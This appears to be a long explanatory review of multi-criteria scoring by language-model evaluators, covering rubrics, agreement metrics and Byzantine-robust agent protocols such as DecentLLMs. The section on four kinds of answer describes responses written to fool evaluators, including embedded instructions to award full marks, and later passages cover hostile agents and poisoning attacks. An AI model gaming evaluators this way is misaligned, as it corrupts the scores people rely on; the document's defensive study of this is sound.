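# Scoring Candidate Answers on Several Criteria with Language-Model Evaluators

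## What does it mean for a language model to score an answer on several criteria?

Multi-criteria scoring uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade text automatically. A developer gives the model a question, a candidate answer and a list of qualities to look for, and the model returns a number for each quality. The developer then uses these numbers to rank answers or reject bad ones. People use this method when answers are too open-ended for an ordinary program to check and human graders would cost too much, as with most explanations, summaries and advice.

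Take the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" and this answer: "As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of its sunlit half. The whole cycle takes 27.3 days." The explanation is right but the number is wrong. The Moon takes 27.3 days to circle the Earth relative to the stars, while the phases repeat about every 29.5 days. Suppose the model's instructions contain these criteria:

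| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The main claim is false | The main claim is true, with serious errors of detail | Every claim is true |
| Relevance | Nothing bears on the question | Half the text bears on the question | All of the text bears on the question |
| Logic | The conclusion contradicts the reasons | A step is missing | Each step follows |

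The model might return 12, 19 and 18, with the lowest score for accuracy because the answer gives a wrong number. The other two scores are high because the answer addresses the question and its reasoning is coherent.

A language model in this role is an *evaluator*, though much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The answer it scores is a *proposal*, a word that fits systems in which several agents (programs built around language models) each submit one. Each quality it scores is a *criterion*. The *rubric* is the written set of criteria, scales and level descriptions, which here is the table. The list (12, 19, 18) is the evaluator's *score vector* for the proposal.

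Definitions of "rubric" vary. Education researchers tend to reserve the word for instruments that describe the work at each level, and would call a bare 0-to-20 scale a rating scale. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats the level descriptions as optional. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say a rubric should state its criteria in natural language, organize them through explicit relationships, divide them into mutually independent units, and allow independent and reproducible checking. Mutual independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. For example, an answer that blamed the Earth's shadow for the Moon's phases would be false, and a grader could reasonably take marks off for logic too, because the conclusion rests on a false premise.

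### Scoring one answer, comparing two, ranking many

The Moon example uses *pointwise* scoring, in which the evaluator grades one proposal on an absolute scale. An evaluator can also pick the better of two answers (*pairwise* comparison) or put a whole set in order (*listwise* ranking). Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that results from one method often don't convert into another. An evaluator can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 and still fail to pick A when the two appear side by side. It can also pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C.

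Those circular preferences make pairwise comparison more expensive. Pointwise scoring of seven proposals takes seven evaluations. Comparing every pair takes 21, or 42 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel the evaluator's bias toward one position. A sorting algorithm could normally skip most of the pairs, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that this doesn't work when preferences are circular. According to the same paper, pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones but are influenced more by superficial traits such as length and tone, whereas adversarial answers fool pointwise scoring more easily.

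Neither absolute scoring nor comparison is better in every case, but many applications need an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modeling among them. Comparing two proposals can establish which is better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

### One overall score or several

A *holistic* rubric produces a single overall judgment, while an *analytic* rubric produces a separate score for each criterion. Chen and colleagues add a third type, *atomic*, which breaks quality into yes-or-no items such as "states that the cycle takes about 29.5 days".

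A single score loses information that can matter. Suppose a second answer gets the 29.5 days right but digresses into tides, and scores (18, 12, 19). Its average is 16.3, the same as for (12, 19, 18). A user who cannot tolerate a false figure would want the second answer, but the averages don't distinguish the two. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives further reasons for separate scores. A developer can find out which criteria the evaluator scores unreliably, and grading each criterion on its own lowers the risk of a *halo*, where a general impression of an answer influences its scores on separate criteria.

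We can write v(i,j,c) for the score that evaluator j gives proposal i on criterion c. Seven proposals, five evaluators and three criteria produce 105 scores, and choosing a proposal usually means reducing them to one number per proposal. This takes two reductions, one over the criteria and one over the evaluators.

The order in which scores are combined across criteria and evaluators can change the result. Suppose three evaluators score the same proposal on three criteria and give it (12, 19, 18), (17, 18, 10) and (6, 20, 16). Averaging each evaluator's scores first gives 16.3, 15 and 14, and the median of those is 15. Taking the median on each criterion first gives (12, 19, 16), which averages 15.7. Using unweighted averages at both steps would give the same result in either order.

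### From essay marking to prompted evaluators

Analytic scoring grew out of the discovery that human graders disagree badly. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between readers was .31. The readers fell into five "schools of thought", which correspond to the factors Haswell (2014) lists in *Review Essay*: ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. Diederich later built a scale with eight five-point criteria, whose scores were weighted and summed. Haswell says Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" for teachers to settle their differences, not as a way to mechanically give a paper one score.

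Researchers working on machine-generated text faced a similar problem decades later. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference, and they track human judgment poorly on open-ended tasks. The alternative was to have people rate the text, often one quality at a time, and collections of these ratings, such as SummEval (summaries) and TopicalChat (dialogue), became benchmarks for automatic evaluators. In 2023 researchers began prompting language models to do the rating. Early examples include G-Eval and the chat benchmark MT-Bench. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reports correlations of often 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgments and aggregate human preferences, but errors on individual answers can cancel out in the aggregate.

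Today the scores have roughly three uses. Benchmarks such as HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, use them to compare models. Developers use them as training rewards for tasks where no program can check the result. Systems of cooperating agents use them to choose among proposals. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a design that uses five criteria scored from 0 to 20. A single inflated score does more harm when choosing an answer than when benchmarking, because it can make a system pick a bad answer, whereas a benchmark averages over many answers.

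### Measuring how good an evaluator is

To test an evaluator, researchers compare its output with *gold labels*, the verdicts they treat as true. Say ten proposals have gold labels and an evaluator gives them these accuracy scores:

| Gold label | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|
| Valid | 18, 16, 15, 9 |
| Invalid | 17, 13, 8, 6, 5, 3 |

The *pass mark* is the lowest score at which the evaluator accepts a proposal. With a pass mark of 12, the evaluator agrees with the gold label on seven of the ten proposals, an *accuracy* of 70%. It accepts two of the six invalid proposals, a *false-accept rate* of 33%, and rejects one of the four valid ones, a *false-reject rate* of 25%. Other papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for example, uses those terms for the rates of accepting bad citations and rejecting good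 ones.

The two rates should be reported separately because accuracy alone doesn't show whether an evaluator makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims that each answer might contain. Over 180 answers, it was wrong on only 4.72% of the claims. But it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its mistakes were accepting absent claims.

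Accuracy also overstates the skill of evaluators that guess. One that rejected all ten proposals in the table would score 60%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of proposals on which the evaluator matches the gold label, and p_e is the share it would match by luck alone, given how often each side labels a proposal valid. In the table, p_o is 0.7 and p_e is 0.5, so κ is 0.4. For the evaluator that rejects everything, κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 evaluators on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. The gap looks much smaller in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement with experts of 0.83 and a median kappa of 0.78, though the first figure comes from 13 studies and the second from 10.

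All of these figures depend on the pass mark. Raising it to 14, for example, lowers the false-accept rate in the example to 17%. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) and many others report *ROC-AUC*, which needs no pass mark. It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid proposal outscores a randomly chosen invalid one. The table contains 24 such pairs, and the valid proposal scores higher in 20 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

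Gold labels can also be levels on a scale, and then the size of a miss matters. *Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. *Quadratic weighted kappa* penalizes each miss by the square of its distance. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average squared distance between the evaluator's level and the gold level on the same answer, and D_e is the same average after pairing every evaluator score with every gold level. Here are three evaluators scoring four answers whose gold levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale:

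| Evaluator | Scores | Exact accuracy | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 50% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.71 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but A swaps two neighboring answers while B puts the worst answer at the top. C never matches the gold level but ranks every answer correctly, so it would work well for picking the best of four answers and badly for applying a fixed pass mark. C is too lenient, which is an error of *severity*, the systematic tendency to score below or above a reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures severity as an offset, the average score minus the average label, which is +1 for C. The paper also computes quadratic weighted kappa for each criterion and averages the results.

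Real evaluators show a milder version of the pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with four criteria on graded scales. Depending on the criterion, it matched the reference level exactly in only 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%. Rank correlations ranged from about 0.70 to 0.79, and scores across the whole rubric were too high on average.

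Gold labels are expensive, but Zhu concludes that a claim about the evaluator itself needs either gold labels or a test that varies the wording of its prompt. Zhu tried a statistic that doesn't require gold labels, a coefficient of internal consistency from educational testing that reflects how similarly the items on a checklist rank the answers. It came to 0.5223 on the evaluator's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts, which contain no errors, so the coefficient depended mostly on the answers.

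### Four kinds of answer

Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of answers the evaluator judges. A *valid* answer is one that is acceptable according to the gold label, even if it is clumsy or terse. For the Moon question, "we see varying amounts of its sunlit half, over about 29.5 days" would be valid.

A *plausible but wrong* answer reads as well as a correct one. "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon" is fluent, relevant and easy to follow, but it explains lunar eclipses, not phases, and a reader must know the subject to spot the error. Zhu's test relied on this kind of error. Where an answer lacked a claim, it usually had a sentence in its place that said something else about the same sub-topic. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise included conversations that were "factually wrong but naturally written", to catch evaluators that judge by one overall impression.

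*Visibly abnormal* answers have an obvious fault, such as an advertisement for telescopes in the middle of the explanation or a lunar cycle of 2,950 days. Jo tested DecentLLMs by inserting advertisements into answers and changing numbers at random, to imitate *Byzantine agents*, which may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding. The categories describe the text, not its sender. A hostile agent that changes 29.5 days to 27.3 produces a plausible wrong answer, which an honest agent could also produce by mistake. An evaluator can catch the 2,950 days without knowing any astronomy, so one that reliably catches such errors may still miss the 27.3.

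The last kind is *written to deceive the evaluator*. Its author wants a high score and may not care about the question. The shadow explanation could include a claim that leading observatories have verified it, or an instruction to award full marks. Such an answer can score well even if it says nothing useful. Yu cites work in which a GPT-4 evaluator gave high rankings to a "null" response of this kind because of how it was phrased.

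## How does a group of agents choose a proposal with these scores?

When several agents answer the same question, the group needs a rule for picking one answer, and the rule has to work even if some agents are hostile. Many designs borrow this rule from blockchains, which are databases that many computers maintain jointly without trusting one another. One agent, the *leader*, proposes an answer, and the others vote on it. If the proposal wins a *quorum*, a fixed share of the votes such as half or two thirds, the group adopts it. If not, another leader makes a proposal.

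Jo points out two weaknesses in this arrangement. A hostile leader wastes a round, which causes a long delay when every round needs slow calls to language models. A leader with a mediocre answer can also win. Suppose seven agents vote, the leader's answer is the fourth best, and each of the others approves it only if it beats their own. The leader and the three agents with worse answers vote for it, giving it a majority of four, so the group adopts it although three better answers exist. DecentLLMs removes the leader, scores every proposal and picks the one with the highest score.

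### The DecentLLMs protocol

DecentLLMs divides its agents into *workers*, which write proposals, and evaluators, which score them. A question passes through these steps:

1. The user sends the question to all the workers. Each one answers without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each worker sends its proposal to all the evaluators through a *Byzantine reliable broadcast*, a messaging procedure that stops a hostile worker from getting different versions accepted by different evaluators.
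3. Each evaluator scores every proposal from 0 to 20 on five criteria, which gives a score vector of five numbers per proposal.
4. The evaluators send their score vectors to one another by the same kind of broadcast, so that every honest evaluator holds the same complete set.
5. For each proposal, every evaluator combines the vectors with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of false vectors cannot drag far. It then picks the proposal with the highest result.
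6. Every evaluator sends the winning proposal to the user, who accepts the answer that a majority of them send. The evaluators also record the question, proposals, scores and signatures on a blockchain.

The evaluators all run the same calculation on the same data, so they don't need to vote at the end. To break a tie, they combine each tied proposal with the latest entry in the blockchain, compute a hash (in effect a random number that anyone can check), and choose the proposal with the largest hash.

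Jo assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that both groups have an honest majority. The number of hostile agents in a group of N must be smaller than ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋, so a group of nine can contain at most three. Honest workers may make mistakes, but Jo assumes they don't write wildly abnormal answers.

### The criteria and the prompt

Jo took the five criteria from a survey of *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently.

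| Criterion | What lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Claims that conflict with established facts |
| Factual fabrication | Invented facts |
| Instruction inconsistency | Failing to do what the question asked |
| Context inconsistency | Straying from the context of the question |
| Logical inconsistency | Faulty reasoning |

A score of 20 is best and 10 is neutral. The criterion names could cause errors because they describe faults, while a high score means the fault is absent. An answer full of contradictions should get close to 0 for "factual contradiction", but an evaluator that scored the amount of contradiction would give it close to 20. The evaluator's instructions are to score how well the answer satisfies each requirement, but Jo reports no test of other names.

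The criteria also overlap, so a single false claim can cost an answer marks for contradiction, fabrication and logic.

The prompt gives the model the role of a "meticulous evaluator" and lists the criteria. It then shows how to grade three imaginary workers whose answers are fairly good, moderate and bad. The question follows, then all the proposals, each labeled with its worker's name. The evaluator replies with all the scores in a fixed format that a program can read. In Jo's sample reply, one worker gets 10, 9, 12, 11 and 10.

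Putting all the proposals and criteria into one prompt greatly reduces the number of calls. Nine evaluators need nine calls to score ten proposals, compared with 90 if they scored each proposal separately and 450 if they also scored each criterion separately. But the scores then depend on which other proposals are in the prompt. Although the scale is absolute, as in pointwise scoring, a mediocre answer may look good next to bad ones. The three imaginary workers may also encourage evaluators to spread their scores out when the real proposals are about equally good. Jo doesn't compare this prompt with one that shows a single proposal, so the size of these effects is unknown.

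Combining the evaluators' vectors for a proposal gives another vector of five numbers, and Jo doesn't say how DecentLLMs turns it into the single score used to rank proposals. The published scores are totals out of 100, which implies that DecentLLMs adds the five numbers. The sample reply above would then score 52.

DecentLLMs seems to combine the evaluators' vectors before taking the sum. If it summed first, each evaluator would contribute a single number, and the geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median. But the winning proposal in Jo's published example has a median total of 84 across the evaluators and a final score of 88.2, so DecentLLMs can't simply have taken the median of the totals.

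### Accuracy and speed

Jo tested the system on 100 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The workers ran small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The evaluators mostly ran much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer on 71 questions, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum.

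However, Jo didn't run the quorum systems, and instead assumed that the leader's answer would rank ⌈(N + 1)/3⌉-th among N workers under the two-thirds rule and ⌈(N + 1)/2⌉-th under the majority rule. With nine workers, these are fourth and fifth place, the lowest places from which a leader can still collect enough votes. The test therefore compares the best-ranked answer with the worst answers that could pass. Under the majority rule, a leader in any of the first five places would win. If each of those places were equally likely, winners would rank third on average, so a real majority quorum would probably score above 50.

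The ranks probably come from the evaluators' scores. If so, the test shows that top-ranked answers are correct more often than middle-ranked ones, though this is a little uncertain for the smaller gap. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of between 4.5 and 5 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because all three rules were tested on the same questions.

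Two missing comparisons matter more. Jo doesn't report the result of a plain vote, in which the group adopts whichever answer letter most workers chose. A plain vote needs no evaluators, so it is the obvious baseline for DecentLLMs. Jo also doesn't report how well the evaluator models answer the questions themselves. If one of them scored above 71 on its own, a user with access to it would do better to ask it directly than to have it grade smaller models. The paper also omits the number of questions on which at least one worker was right, so we can't tell how many of the 29 failures were due to the evaluators.

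The speed test has a similar limitation. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of the number of Byzantine agents, while the time for leader-based systems rose almost linearly with that number. Jo simulated those systems and assumed the worst case, in which Byzantine agents lead one round after another. One of the simulated systems gives each leader up to three rounds, so three Byzantine leaders could waste nine rounds.

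When leaders are ordered randomly, long runs of hostile leaders are rare. If three of nine possible leaders are hostile, the group goes through an average of 0.43 hostile leaders before it reaches an honest one. The worst case still matters if attackers can predict who will lead next and target that agent.

### Ten answers to one question

Jo also publishes the scores for one question with ten proposals. Worker 9 is hostile. One of the nine evaluators is also hostile and gave worker 9 a score of 100 and everyone else 0. The last column below shows the range of the eight honest evaluators' totals.

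| Worker | Answer | Final score | Honest evaluators' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | 88.2 | 66–100 |
| 6 | Correct | 84.5 | 66–100 |
| 1 | Correct | 83.8 | 52–100 |
| 8 | Incorrect | 83.0 | 49–100 |
| 2 | Correct | 80.4 | 60–100 |
| 3 | Correct | 55.6 | 19–100 |
| 0 | Incorrect | 45.1 | 21–75 |
| 4 | Incorrect | 43.5 | 27–50 |
| 5 | Incorrect | 42.0 | 17–94 |
| 9 | Incorrect (hostile) | 28.5 | 0–39 |

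The system picked worker 7's answer, which was correct. The correct answer has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, a ROC-AUC of 0.92. In the other two pairs, worker 8's incorrect answer outscored the correct answers of workers 2 and 3.

Worker 8's score is less surprising because only two of the five criteria concern facts. A relevant, well-reasoned answer could score zero on both and still total 60, which is more than worker 3 got for a correct answer.

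The individual evaluators were less reliable than the panel. Only four of the eight honest evaluators gave their top score exclusively to correct answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave its top score to worker 8 alone and would have picked the wrong answer. The other three had a wrong answer tied for first place, including Qwen3-32B, which gave 100 to five proposals. The evaluators also disagreed widely about some proposals. Worker 3's correct answer got 19 from o4-mini and 100 from Qwen3-32B, while worker 5's wrong answer got 17 from Qwen3-235B and 94 from GPT-4o.

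A plain vote would probably have succeeded here too. Five of the ten workers gave the correct letter, so a wrong letter could at best have tied with it, if the other five had all chosen that letter.

The table shows that strong evaluators can prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and that a low score doesn't always mean an answer is wrong. It doesn't show how common either problem is, because it covers only one question. The 25 pairs reuse the same ten answers, so they are far from independent, and the figure of 23 out of 25 is only weak evidence about other questions.

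Worker 9's low score is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. Jo acknowledges that the hostile answers contained clear signs of malicious content, such as advertisements and altered numbers. A hostile worker that submitted worker 8's answer would have scored 83.0.

### Voting on a leader's proposal

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Trusted MultiLLMN, which keeps the leader but gives some agents' votes more weight than others. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of the others writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes 0 if its own is better and 1 otherwise. The leader's answer passes if the votes for it, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the total weight. A second round of messages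 then confirms the result.

Each agent's weight is αA + βB, where A is its share of the group's total quality rating, B is its share of the total trust rating, and α and β add up to 1. Here is an example with α = β = 0.5:

| Agent | Quality share | Trust share | Weight | Approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| First follower | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | No |
| Second follower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Yes |
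| Third follower | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes |

Three of the four agents approve, which would be enough with equal votes. But their combined weight is 0.65, so the proposal fails.

Unlike DecentLLMs, this system uses scores to weight votes. An agent's past quality determines how much its vote counts, but the vote itself is a single yes-or-no comparison between the leader's answer and the agent's own. Luo and colleagues don't say how an agent should measure the quality of the two answers. An agent that overrates its own work will reject good proposals.

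Luo and colleagues set the first quality ratings by having 15 volunteers grade ten models on memory, everyday tasks, art, logic and code. They drew the trust ratings from probability distributions, so their simulations don't test whether the system can learn which agents to distrust. The simulations measure how often the group agrees, which isn't the same as how often it agrees on a correct answer.

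The same volunteers rated the system's answers. Their satisfaction was 20.5% higher than with a randomly chosen single model, and 8.8% higher than with a group of models that skipped the vote. In another test, four models proposed instructions for avoiding 20 traffic accidents. The instructions that won the vote averaged 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. The volunteers judged how good the instructions looked, and nobody tested whether they would have prevented an accident.

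BlockAgents, which Bei Chen and four co-authors published in 2024, is closer to DecentLLMs because it separates workers from evaluators. These details come from secondary accounts. According to Jo, the evaluators judge the workers' answers, and each tries to build a block containing its assessments and the rewards the workers should receive. The first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators then debate the block over several rounds, and it needs a majority to pass. If it fails too many times, the process restarts with a new leader.

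According to this description, the leader in BlockAgents proposes a set of assessments rather than its own answer. The majority-quorum baseline in Jo's accuracy test assumes that the leader proposes a middle-ranked answer, so it is a poor model of BlockAgents.

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the procedure "Proof-of-Thought" and adds that agents stake something of value on their behavior. Luo and colleagues report that BlockAgents kept the accuracy lost to data-poisoning attacks under 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks under 5%. But they describe it as a way to protect the training of language models, whereas the other two accounts describe a way to coordinate agents that answer questions. Comparing these figures with the results for DecentLLMs would be unwise without knowing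 what the attacks were. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, also lists AgentChain, a question-answering system that three of the BlockAgents researchers published in 2026 with new collaborators.

### Solving the problem before scoring

In Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent is both a worker and an evaluator. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, designed it for networks in which an agent may be able to reach only some of the others, its neighbors. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbors' answers. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbors the system should withstand. It then reads the remaining answers and their scores, and revises or keeps its own answer. The agents repeat this for several rounds.

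For example, suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of the neighbors' answers score below 0.7. The agent discards the lowest three and keeps the ones that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

Discarding answers could leave an agent with nothing to read, so the network needs enough connections. Lee and colleagues require it to be *(F + 1)-robust*, which means that in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent in one of the groups has F + 1 or more neighbors outside its group. They prove that in such a network, a reliable agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Because this guarantee only covers scores, an agent that scores answers poorly can still keep wrong answers and discard right ones.

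The scoring prompt instructs the agent to solve the problem step by step, evaluate the proposed answer, and return one number from 0 (clearly incorrect) to 1 (clearly correct), with no separate criteria. Solving the problem first, a step the DecentLLMs prompt doesn't include, gives the agent something to check the answer against.

But the instructions conflict, because another part of the prompt requires the model to respond with only a single number. A model that can't reason before it responds therefore has no chance to work out a solution. If it wrote out its steps anyway, the program would take the first number as the score and cap it at 1, so a reply that began with "Step 1" would get full marks. When the program finds no number, it records 0.5.

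Lee and colleagues compared their system, Self-Anchored Consensus, with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents report how confident they are and the group favors the confident ones. The hostile agents always claimed full confidence, which damaged CP-WBFT badly. In one test on competition mathematics, four agents ran GPT-4o mini, two ran the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one was hostile. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was correct on 78 to 79% of problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 38 to 49% with CP-WBFT.

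It is more useful to compare these results with the agents' accuracy before they exchanged any answers. The GPT-4o mini agents were already right 77 to 81% of the time, so scoring protected their accuracy but did not raise it. Smaller open models showed some gain on the MATH-500 benchmark, where the honest majority reached 73 to 75%, while the stronger agents had started at 68%.

A test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, had the opposite result. Four of its agents faced three hostile ones on HMMT-25, a set of problems from a mathematics competition. All four solved every problem at the start, so a plain vote among the seven agents before the first round would have scored 100%. After six rounds, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT.

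The hostile agents were also easy to catch, because they sent answers that a weak model had written for unrelated questions. Lee and colleagues list testing only this type of attack as a limitation. They also warn that an overconfident agent may discard its neighbors' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

Lee and colleagues criticize DecentLLMs for being fragile when evaluators' scores vary a lot, and for requiring a connection between every worker and every evaluator. The totals of 19 and 100 for worker 3's answer suggest that such variation is a concern. But they didn't test their own system against DecentLLMs, and it needs more calls. It makes n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 for seven agents and six rounds, while DecentLLMs makes 19 for ten workers and nine evaluators.

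### Paying for quality

Scores can also decide who gets paid. In *decentralized inference*, independent operators run language models for a network's users, and the network needs some way to reward good answers. Proof of Quality does this by scoring the answers, since proving mathematically that an operator ran the right model correctly is slow and costly. In Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, the score is a weighted sum of six measures:

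| Measure | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Quality rating of the model that wrote the answer | 0.15 |
| Usual quality of that model for its cost | 0.10 |
| Structure, such as length, format and repetition | 0.20 |
| Similarity in meaning to a reference text | 0.25 |
| Consistency between the question and the answer | 0.15 |
| Agreement among evaluators | 0.15 |

Most of these come from simple rules or from small models trained to compare texts. The first two don't depend on the answer, so a quarter of the score is fixed before the operator's model writes anything. An operator could exploit this by claiming to run a better model than it does, unless the network can check.

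Adding more measures made the score worse. On 2,000 answers and summaries, the weighted sum had a correlation of 0.513 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.754 for the best single evaluator. Consistency with the question and agreement among evaluators caused the drop because they tended to reward worse answers. Their correlations with the reference ratings were −0.437 and −0.384 overall. For question answering alone they were −0.571 and −0.553, while for summaries they were weakly positive.

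Dropping both measures raised the correlation of the sum to 0.760, slightly above that of the best single evaluator. Tian and colleagues appear to have chosen which measures to drop using the same 2,000 texts on which they report the improvement, so a gain of 0.006 may not carry over to new texts. Their description of the experiment is also incomplete, since the table of settings still contains a reminder to fill in the actual counts and models.

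## How does an evaluator produce a score for each criterion?

The scores depend on both the prompt and the answer. A developer has to choose the criteria, describe the levels of each scale, decide whether to include examples or ask for reasons, and write a program that turns the evaluator's reply into numbers.

Developers tend to make these choices by intuition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis that found fewer than 8% of papers that use an LLM judge check it against human judgment. They varied the prompt, the scale and the model in two kinds of task. In one, ten models rated sentences for sentiment or toxicity. In the other, the models were given the right answers to very hard questions and decided whether other answers were correct. The choice of model affected the results most, but the prompt and the scale also changed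 them.

### Choosing the criteria

A developer can take criteria from an existing scheme, as Jo did for DecentLLMs, or ask a language model to write them. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested the second option in *Learning to Judge* with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They used four collections of texts that people had already rated: dialogue replies, chatbot answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries. For each collection, a model wrote five to eight criteria, each with a name, a description and a scale, and then scored the texts on them.

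When the models were given only a description of the task, an average of 91% of their distinct criteria for dialogue matched one that people had used. The average was 87% for chatbot answers, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries.

A model can name the right criterion and still apply it badly. When the models scored texts on the human criteria without examples, their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.77 to 0.81 for dialogue, but only at −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries.

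Different models also apply the same criterion differently. Siro and colleagues had several models score texts on criteria written by GPT-4o and Llama. They measured the models' agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when evaluators give identical scores and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 for dialogue. For biomedical summaries it never exceeded 0.19, and for "accuracy" it was 0.16 with GPT-4o's version of the criterion and 0.07 with Llama's.

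Agreement was as poor on clarity and coherence as on accuracy, and a lack of medical knowledge would explain only the poor agreement on accuracy. Another possible cause is that the summaries were all of similar quality. The intraclass correlation falls when texts differ little, because the evaluators have few real differences to agree on.

Siro and colleagues measured how consistently models apply criteria by comparing the scores each model gave with and without examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and collections, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time on model-written criteria and 71% on human-written ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models apply their own criteria more effectively than human ones. A model can save time by drafting criteria, but this experiment gives no reason to think it will apply them more consistently.

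### Describing the levels and adding examples

An evaluator given only "accuracy, 0 to 20" has to decide whether to deduct 2 points or 12 for one wrong number. Descriptions of each score level settle such questions in advance.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three prompts. The shortest gave only the task and the scale. The second added fuller instructions and a few examples. The longest also described every level of the scale, set out scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure, and gave more examples. For sentiment, the prompt made almost no difference. For toxicity, the longest prompt cut the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The human raters had disagreed more about toxicity than about sentiment, so detailed instructions may help most when a criterion is open to interpretation. But the longest prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't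 show which of them helped.

When evaluators checked answers, detailed prompts rarely changed accuracy, but they lowered the share of errors that were false accepts by 28.9 percentage points. The average accuracy of 96.5% is probably too high, because the gold label for 553 of the 600 answers was the verdict that at least 90% of the tested designs gave. A mistake that nearly all of them made would therefore count as correct.

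In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't rerun the same design to see how often its verdicts change by chance, so some of the smaller differences between designs could be random variation.

Adding scored examples to the prompt doesn't always help. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) used small models to score conversations on ten qualities, such as empathy and relevance. It compared prompts with only the name of the quality, with a definition, and with one or three scored examples. A definition without examples worked best for eight qualities, while three examples worked best for relevance and non-repetition.

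They chose these winners from many combinations of prompt, model and conversation excerpt, using at most about 60 conversations per quality, so some probably won by luck. On new conversations, none of their systems beat the organizers' baseline on average, although they did better on most individual qualities. The baseline used a single prompt for all ten qualities.

### Reasons and evidence before the score

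A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If it writes the score first, its explanation can justify the score but can't affect it. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) contains a prompt with this weakness. It instructs GPT-4o to add up points, including one for relevance and another for answering a substantial part of the question, but to give the total before the evidence.

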